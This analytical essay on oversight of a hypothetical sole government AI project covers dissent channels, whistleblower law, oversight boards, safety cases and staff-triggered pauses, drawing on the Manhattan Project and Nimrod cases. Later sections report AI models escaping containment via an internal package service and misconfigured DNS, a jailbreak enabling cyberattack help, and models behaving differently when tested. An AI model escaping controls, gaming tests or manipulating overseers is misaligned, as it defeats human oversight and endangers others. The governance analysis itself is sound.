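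Departures like these could change a safety decision. Suppose a company has 20 assessors, 8 of them distrust a new model, and approval needs two-thirds of the votes. If everyone stays and votes honestly, 12 of the 20 approve, which is too few, and the model has to wait. If 6 of the doubters have already left for other companies, 12 of the remaining 14 approve and the model passes. A sole project would probably keep all 8 doubters, but that helps only if they vote honestly. If 4 of them vote with the majority to protect their jobs, the model passes by 16 votes to 4.

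### Why a threat to resign loses its force

Suppose an assessor would give up to two years' pay to avoid endorsing a model they distrust. Where several companies are hiring, resigning might cost six months' pay, so the director has to take a threat to resign seriously. In a sole project, resigning could mean leaving the field and losing perhaps five years' pay, so the director can ignore the threat.

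Security clearances make this worse. By withdrawing the clearance of a researcher in a sole project, a government can shut them out of every job in the country at the frontier of the field, possibly without having to dismiss them. A researcher dismissed by a company loses only one job.

Secrecy also makes resigning much less effective as a protest. If people who resign can't explain why, outsiders can't tell whether they left in protest, from exhaustion, or to move with their family. And with no rival to join, they can't show that a more careful method works by using it to build a model.

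Some faults might then stay hidden. Forethought lists secret loyalties among the dangers of a single project, where someone trains a model to covertly serve a few people. With few independent experts outside the project, an objection from inside might be the only warning.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project had nearly all these features, and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is known for leaving it over its purpose. He had come to Los Alamos from Britain to help build a deterrent to a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Rotblat was writing some 40 years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. Near the end of 1944, when it seemed evident that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to go home.

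The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though his superior, James Chadwick, had approved the visits. The dossier also included dated conversations that Rotblat could easily show were invented. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box containing all his papers disappeared on the way.

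Rotblat could ask to return to the University of Liverpool, but the American authorities still nearly stopped him from leaving the Manhattan Project, according to an interview summary published by Digital Commonwealth. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that the Germans would fail.

There is no sign that Rotblat's departure changed the project. His colleagues never heard his reason for leaving, so they could not respond to it. Rotblat concluded from conversations before and long after he left that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. Among those who did, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. This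 last group fits Hirschman's account well, though the evidence is Rotblat's memory of what others told him.

### The Franck report and the Szilard petition

People inside the Manhattan Project could talk fairly freely about technical problems. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow weekly meetings where any scientist with a white badge could discuss work from across the laboratory, Priscilla McMillan told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell later called this kind of talk among members "horizontal" voice, and talk addressed to the people in charge "vertical" voice. Scientists who tried to reach the people in charge about the use of the bomb had much less success.

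In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The scientists argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race. They also answered the sunk-cost argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money spent. They thought the public would understand keeping a weapon for an extreme emergency.

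Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project, attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Military censors later inked out one sentence and altered others.

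On 16 June a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence in effect answered the proposal for a demonstration, reporting that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (*Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, 1945). Five days later the committee of officials that handled atomic policy concluded that the United States should use the bomb without warning (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The museum notes that the committee had already made such a recommendation.

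The neglected report contained a better forecast than some the government later relied on. Franck and colleagues thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviets took four years, less than American intelligence still expected in 1949. The forecast may have been lucky, but leaders who turn away objectors also lose access to whatever else those people know.

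Leo Szilard, a physicist who had also served on Franck's committee, wrote the petition, and about 70 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test.

Szilard used the official route and gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves kept it until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as "Secret". Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

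Groves had been looking for ways to act against Szilard since at least 4 July, when he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for information (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Officials later compiled lists that divided the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published details of the lists with the *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation. That is plausible, but they don't prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

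Neither document altered the decision. McMillan believes that better delivery would not have changed it either, because all the pressure on Truman was to end the war quickly. As a senator, Truman had led an investigation into waste in defence plants, but Groves persuaded his committee to leave the Manhattan Project alone. The dissenters had more influence after the war, when secrecy loosened. Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear dangers, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

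These scientists objected to using a weapon, not to a finding that it was safe. The panel admitted that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems, and Groves could say the same of Szilard. An AI assessor who disputed a test result would have a stronger claim to be heard, because judging the test would be their job.

### Leaving and speaking out in 2026

AI researchers today have far more choice of employer. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which gave people with similar worries another place to work. But it also added a strong competitor to the AI race, so their departure may have done harm as well as good.

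Other former employees have tried to warn the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

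OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. These accounts come from the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers sent, but they know it exists, and the three could publish a letter saying the company's messages about the dismissals had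 discouraged open disagreement.

| What a worried employee can do | Recent example | In a secret sole project |
|---|---|---|
| Join or found another developer | Anthropic's founders | Impossible within the country |
| Resign and warn the public | Coxon and Robinson | Possible in general terms, but the details would be secret |
| Talk to an outside evaluator | The researchers' contact with METR | Only if the project admits evaluators |
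| Contest a dismissal in public | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Difficult if the evidence is secret |

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026). If many people followed this advice, the companies would lose skilled labour, and their leaders might slow down to win it back. But the companies would also lose the staff most likely to oppose a bad approval, as in the example of the 20 assessors. Whether a mass departure improves safety therefore depends on how badly the companies need the people who leave. Staff at a sole project would face the same choice on worse terms, since leaving would mean giving up their field and perhaps keeping quiet about the reason.

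### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the models that use the most computing power to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

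These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a fault by accident would have to rely on more general laws. The list of recipients also omits private evaluators such as METR. A state generally can't regulate the federal government's operations, so SB 53 would probably not apply to a laboratory run by a federal agency.

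The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees, but not if they make classified information public. They have to take a classified concern to an authorised recipient, such as an inspector general. The Act doesn't cover the main intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate protections that the executive branch mostly enforces itself. Hastings-Woodhouse points to another law, made permanent in 2016, that protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That law also excludes work for intelligence agencies. A project's staff could therefore have fewer protections if the government housed it in the National Security Agency instead of the Energy Department.

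Employees also have little protection against losing a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance denial. Congress has since banned withdrawing a clearance as a reprisal, but the employee's appeal stays largely within the executive branch. An employee today might never see the evidence, whereas Rotblat could refute the invented conversations in his dossier.

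The phrase "substantial and specific" is also hard to apply to AI. An assessor who puts the chance of losing control of a model at 2 per cent may be unable to say how or when it would happen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard is easier to meet, though it would also protect more people who raise false alarms.

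In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers or security weaknesses to federal officials, Congress or their own managers, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive that right. The bill was drafted with AI companies in mind and would not open classified work to the public. It lapses if it is not law by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

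### A dissent channel that must resolve the concern

Protecting staff from reprisal doesn't oblige anyone to act on their warnings. Several American agencies have dissent channels, through which staff can object to a policy or decision, but some only inform leaders of the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a state AI project adopt a channel that requires disputes to be resolved, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions.

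A researcher who thought a model was unsafe would submit a case. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally outside the researcher's chain of command, would review the case and decide it, and the researcher could appeal. Both contractors and government employees could use this channel. Fear of reprisals has often deterred people from using such channels, so a surrogate could argue the case to keep the researcher anonymous.

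Under this process, Szilard's opponents could not have just filed his objection away. The process would also have helped Roy Woodruff at Livermore, whose director discouraged him from sending written corrections. But anonymity is hard to protect in a secret project. If only five people have seen a test result, a manager who hears an objection to it has a one in five chance of guessing who objected, even without other clues.

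The reviewers may also not be independent enough. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing them from the project's internal audit team, whose members would still work for the project and might share its sense of mission. A decision that takes three months is also of little use if the model has been doing research in the meantime. The process would need a rule delaying the disputed step until the reviewers decide, at least when the possible harm is severe.

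For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that has carried warnings of national security threats to the president and other senior officials since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, it delivered each message to all recipients at the same time. That would avoid the chain of intermediaries that delayed Szilard's petition, but senders still depended on the National Security Agency, which alone could transmit messages.

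The federal office that handles whistleblower complaints has called it "untested" whether statutory protections cover the use of such channels. Congress would need to settle the question before a project's staff could rely on one.

### Whether experts who cannot leave fight harder

Having nowhere else to work might make researchers more willing to object. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that limited options for leaving can encourage people to act collectively, and criticises the view that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Researchers who have to live with a project's decisions have more reason to organise and improve them. On this view, a sole project could have a larger and more determined internal opposition than any company with competitors.

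The Chicago scientists are some evidence for this, since they organised a committee and a petition instead of leaving. But by the summer of 1945 their laboratory had finished most of its work for the bomb, so they had time to think about how it would be used but little power to delay it. The staff at Los Alamos still had that power, but they were working as hard as they could to prepare for the test.

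A project that needs scarce experts has to listen to them, even if they would find it painful to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. The threat worked because the employees could all move to the same employer. But they used it against the board, which had the authority to restrain OpenAI, so powerful staff don't necessarily make a project more careful.

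Staff in a project without competitors could still refuse to work, and a joint refusal by irreplaceable people would be hard to ignore. Individuals would be easier to remove, even senior ones. Alvin Weinberg, for example, was removed as director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Researchers' bargaining power would shrink as AI did more of the research. Suppose 30 of a project's 300 researchers refuse to continue. If people do all the work and contribute equally, the project loses 10 per cent of its research, but if AI does 80 per cent of the work, it loses only 2 per cent. The project could also restrict its most dangerous work to a smaller group, so that fewer people would know enough to object.

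The few people who check the AI's work might become more powerful for a time. If five reviewers share the job of approving every major result, one resignation removes a fifth of the project's review capacity. The director could hire more people, but might find it quicker to let a model do the reviewing. A model might raise objections too, but its developers can retrain it and may unintentionally make it less candid, as happened in Google's training run.

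Staff who want a binding dissent channel, or the right to take a concern to Congress, have the best chance of getting it when the project is recruiting them. Once AI does most of the research, the project's leaders would have much less reason to agree.

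## Boards, safety cases and pause rules proposed for a sole AI project

Staff who have the right to object also need someone with the power to act on their reports. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving that power to a board that Congress would create by law. At fixed points, the board would read a written safety case and decide whether a government AGI project could continue. Employees could halt a training run themselves, and a separate team would estimate the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project should exist, and no government has tried the design.

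### A board with the power to refuse

The project would need the board's approval to train a large model with more computing power than it had used before, and to use a trained model for certain kinds of internal research. Changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new testing method, would need a simple majority, while starting to use a new model inside the project or resuming training after a pause would need a supermajority.

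Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilian technical experts to be full members, unlike the four physicists who only advised the committee that handled atomic policy in 1945. The proposed model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can come from one party, and the law requires all of them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The board's powers are a poorer model, because the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them.

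An AI board of this kind would mostly counter the pressures on the project's director. Its members would not have promised anyone a date or chosen how to spend the money. A director who privately wanted to wait could also blame the board for the delay. The board would do less to counter fear of an adversary, because its members would hear the same warnings as everyone else. The proposal leaves strategy to other officials, but Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that worries about competitiveness could still affect how much risk the members accept.

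A president could weaken the board through appointments, without changing the law. Suppose each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of voting for a particular unsafe model, and a supermajority means two-thirds of the members in office.

| Membership of the board | Unsafe model passes by simple majority | Unsafe model passes by supermajority |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent members | 16% | 3% |
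| Three independent members and two who always approve | 66% | 22% |
| Three independent members and two empty seats | 22% | 22% |

Under the supermajority rule, leaving two seats empty weakens the board as much as filling them with loyalists. If the law required four votes regardless of how many seats were filled, three members could not approve anything, and the president would have to fill the vacancies before the project could continue. Real members would also see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, which would raise every figure in the right-hand column.

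Presidents can remove members too. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission years before his term was due to end. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests copying that commission's appointment rules.

The experts' verdict may depend largely on who is chosen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas judged the risk differently from those who didn't. A government could therefore appoint experts who saw little to worry about and defend the choice by pointing out that they were distinguished computer scientists. The proposal instead recommends people with specific expertise in catastrophic risks, for example from independent research groups such as METR.

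### Safety cases at fixed checkpoints

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Hastings-Woodhouse would require one at four points:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data
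- before post-training, which shapes how the model behaves
- before the project's own staff use the model
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

The developers would have to hold a model back until they persuaded a supermajority of the board that it was safe, even if nobody had found a fault in it. Because the developers would bear the burden of proof, an official with a deadline could not treat a missing test as a pass.

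The checkpoint for extra access is the easiest to get around. If the board accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent per request, it would refuse a package of new permissions with a 3 per cent risk, but it would approve the same package split into four requests at about 0.75 per cent each. Ten approvals at the limit would add up to a risk of nearly 10 per cent. A cap on the total risk over a model's lifetime would prevent this.

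Hastings-Woodhouse compares the standard of proof with the one for American reactors, whose designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate this frequency from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes. An AI model has no comparable list of parts, so its developers would have to rely heavily on testing the whole model. They would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show from tests alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. They could run that many, but the result would mean little if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can do this.

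The proposal acknowledges that the project may be able to train very advanced models before it can make watertight safety cases for them. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A board that took the rule literally might have to refuse every request for years, while the president and Congress pressed it to accept a weaker safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

The British Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, failed badly. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe.

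The contractor BAE Systems and the ministry's project team had prepared the safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an inquiry into the wider causes of the accident, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

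BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", so anyone who checked the list could have seen that the analysis was unfinished. The ministry accepted the work with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. QinetiQ, which was meant to provide an independent check, didn't ask the obvious questions either.

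Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that this had fatally undermined the safety case process by turning it into paperwork. The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fault that destroys one aircraft in a fleet every 20 years on average still has a 22 per cent chance of causing no loss in any given 30-year period.

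No commercial rival was pushing the ministry to hurry. In a later speech (UK Judiciary, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*), Haddon-Cave mentioned budget cuts and a major reorganisation as distractions at the time. The review also blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. Some of these are hard to classify as pressure, so the approval may have been careless rather than premature in the sense used here. A sole AI project could make the same mistake after running several models in-house without a disaster. It would have less excuse, because each new model is a different system, while the ministry was judging a familiar type of aircraft.

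Haddon-Cave said in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. The ministry set up an independent authority for military airworthiness and kept safety cases but changed its approach to them. Keeping them had some merit, because the written list of open hazards was one of the few places where an alert reader could have seen the problem before the accident. An AI board could go further and refuse to consider a case until the developers had closed every serious hazard on the list. The developers would then be tempted to classify more hazards as minor, so someone else would have to classify them.

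### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

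In November, OpenAI described its current system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, OpenAI relies on isolating and monitoring the model because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is enough alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in the danger, which supports the view that internal use is at least as serious a step as release.

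The biggest difference from the design for a state project is who decides. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board overrule the leaders.

Two incidents in 2026 undermined the argument that isolation would contain a research model. In July a model got around its controls through an internal service for software packages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems. On 20 September an agent working on a search exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot through badly configured DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. A safety case that assumed the model could not reach the internet would have been wrong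 both times. Writing the assumption down would have let reviewers identify which later approvals depended on it, though it wouldn't have prevented either escape.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four outside organisations as the company's first embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, a process for disputes, cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest, and rules on what the assessors can publish. The assessors are more independent than QinetiQ seems to have been in practice, but they still work there at OpenAI's invitation.

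### Pauses that any employee can trigger

A review every few months can't deal with a model that starts behaving dangerously in the middle of a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any technical employee who suspects extreme and imminent danger could halt the run through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

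The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would be reported to the board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centres would have no outside connection. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord.

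This design helps most with the pressures of rank and mission identity. It lets a junior researcher stop work before persuading anyone, whereas a dissent process changes nothing until others are persuaded. One six-hour false alarm a month would take up less than 1 per cent of the project's time. A spy could use the rule to slow the project, but not by much, since a longer pause needs senior approval.

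OpenAI's September incident suggests that human decisions may delay a shutdown more than the equipment does. Monitoring software detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. It has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that cuts off frontier models if the Control Room itself fails. The faster cutoff saves little time if staff still need two hours to decide whether to order it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule, the person who began checking could have stopped the run immediately.

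Staff could become unwilling to use their right to pause, even if it stayed in the rulebook. A researcher who had interrupted an expensive run unnecessarily might hesitate the next time, especially if colleagues had complained. Managers could start asking for "a bit more evidence" before anyone called the designated colleague. A project that went a year without a pause should probably check whether its staff were still willing to call one.

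### Measuring risk separately from managing it

The board would also get risk estimates from a monitoring team that had no part in deciding how to respond. At each checkpoint, the team would estimate the probability of each serious outcome, such as losing control of the model, and forecast the danger several steps ahead.

The separation protects the estimate from people who want a particular decision, such as assessors hoping to get an expensive model approved. Forecasting risk might help even more, because the team could warn the board about a model before the project had paid for it. Barnett and Scher's open research questions about a US national project include how it could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. One sign would be a forecast that risk would exceed the limit two models from now.

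Separating the people who assess risks from those who manage them can also stop the two groups talking to each other. The US National Research Council raised this concern in 1983, writing mainly about hazardous chemicals. It wanted a clear distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, but did not recommend separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes in AI justify a separate team and suggests weekly meetings to keep it informed.

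A bigger problem is that nobody has a proven method for estimating these risks. If honest experts put a risk anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a director could get low numbers without anyone cheating by recruiting the team from the low end of that range. The board could partly guard against this by scoring the forecasters on smaller, more frequent events, such as whether the next model would break a given safeguard in testing. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that the team might use the project's own models to forecast, with the board's approval. The board would have good reason to refuse, because a model could then influence the judgement of its own safety or its successor's.

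### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a private company, released its frontier model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without Fable's strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to deny Fable to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. To comply, it suspended the model for every customer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

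The government cited national security. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that made Fable help with cyberattacks when it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic accepted that Fable could be jailbroken but objected to the order. It said probably no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model on the market.

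Even if both of Anthropic's points are true, they don't settle the matter. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic itself thought the version without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily remove Fable's safeguards, the public would in effect have that version. The important question was how easily they could do so, and outsiders had little evidence to answer it. Days before the launch, officials had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations.

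The restriction was temporary. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public, and cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

The order is good evidence that a government can act quickly against a model it doesn't own, even when the builder objects, but much weaker evidence that a state would do the same with its own model. The order disrupted Anthropic's business, but the officials who issued it didn't have to give up a project of their own or break a promise. It was also an export control, which limits who can have access to a technology. A sole project that kept its model in-house and employed only citizens might never do anything such an order could forbid. The reported warning came from researchers at another company, and a secret state project would lose that kind of scrutiny.

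Governments may also judge a dangerous capability differently when they control it. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to carry out cyberattacks. In the week before Fable's release, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The order divided the testing among several security bodies, including the NSA. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to find it safe enough for its own staff to use.

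The American record of regulating public power plants and hospitals also suggests that a state would regulate its own project more leniently than a private one. But states sometimes stop their own dangerous work. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats in Colorado, the Energy Department's only plant for making the plutonium cores of warheads. The department halted production there later that year and never resumed it. The end of the Cold War made it much easier to keep production halted. The investigators also had an environmental law to enforce and did not work for the department.

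### Checks that a government can repeal

Forethought's objection that checks based on policy are easier to abandon than checks a project needs to survive competition applies to all of these safeguards. Forethought also asks what would stop a sole project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power. Its main worry is a small group seizing control, but the question applies equally to safety reviews, because a sole project would lose no customers by abolishing its safety board.

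Competition does not protect these safety rules very well either, because customers rarely see them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy let it lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it, and says one advantage of a state project is that a single set of limits could apply to everybody. Companies can also rewrite their rules whenever they like. OpenAI began doing so in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run, but nothing outside the company would have stopped it from loosening them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, says that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory ones.

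A law is harder to reverse than a company policy. Abolishing the board would take votes in both houses of Congress, and a president who ignored the board would be acting illegally. But Congress can still grant exemptions, as it did to let the Tennessee Valley Authority finish the Tellico Dam. Budget cuts could also leave the board with all its legal powers but no staff to read the safety cases.

Someone also has to be able to enforce the law. American courts usually hear a case only if whoever brings it has standing, meaning they have suffered a concrete injury, and hardly anyone outside a secret project could show one. Congress could try to give the board the right to sue, with judges hearing classified evidence in private. A more direct method would be to lock large training runs so that they could start only with a code held by the board alone. If allies helped pay for the project, a treaty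 could require their consent before the United States removed a safety checkpoint, much as the Concorde treaty made it hard for Britain to abandon the aircraft.

Setting the criteria before anyone has seen the results would also help, as it did with the 2020 vaccine guidance. But AI changes quickly, and some criteria will turn out to be wrong. A project could let its board tighten a limit at any time but loosen one only for models whose testing had not yet begun. Leaders could then still correct a bad rule, but they could not change it to get a particular model approved.

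Together these measures answer Forethought fairly well for the project's first few models. A president who wanted to defy the board at that stage would need money from Congress and the cooperation of hundreds of researchers, some of whom would probably refuse or tell outsiders. Later, if the models did most of the research and gave the government a large military advantage, a president could defy the board with far fewer people. A court order or a budget vote might then have little effect, and Hastings-Woodhouse's design includes nothing that would clearly replace them.
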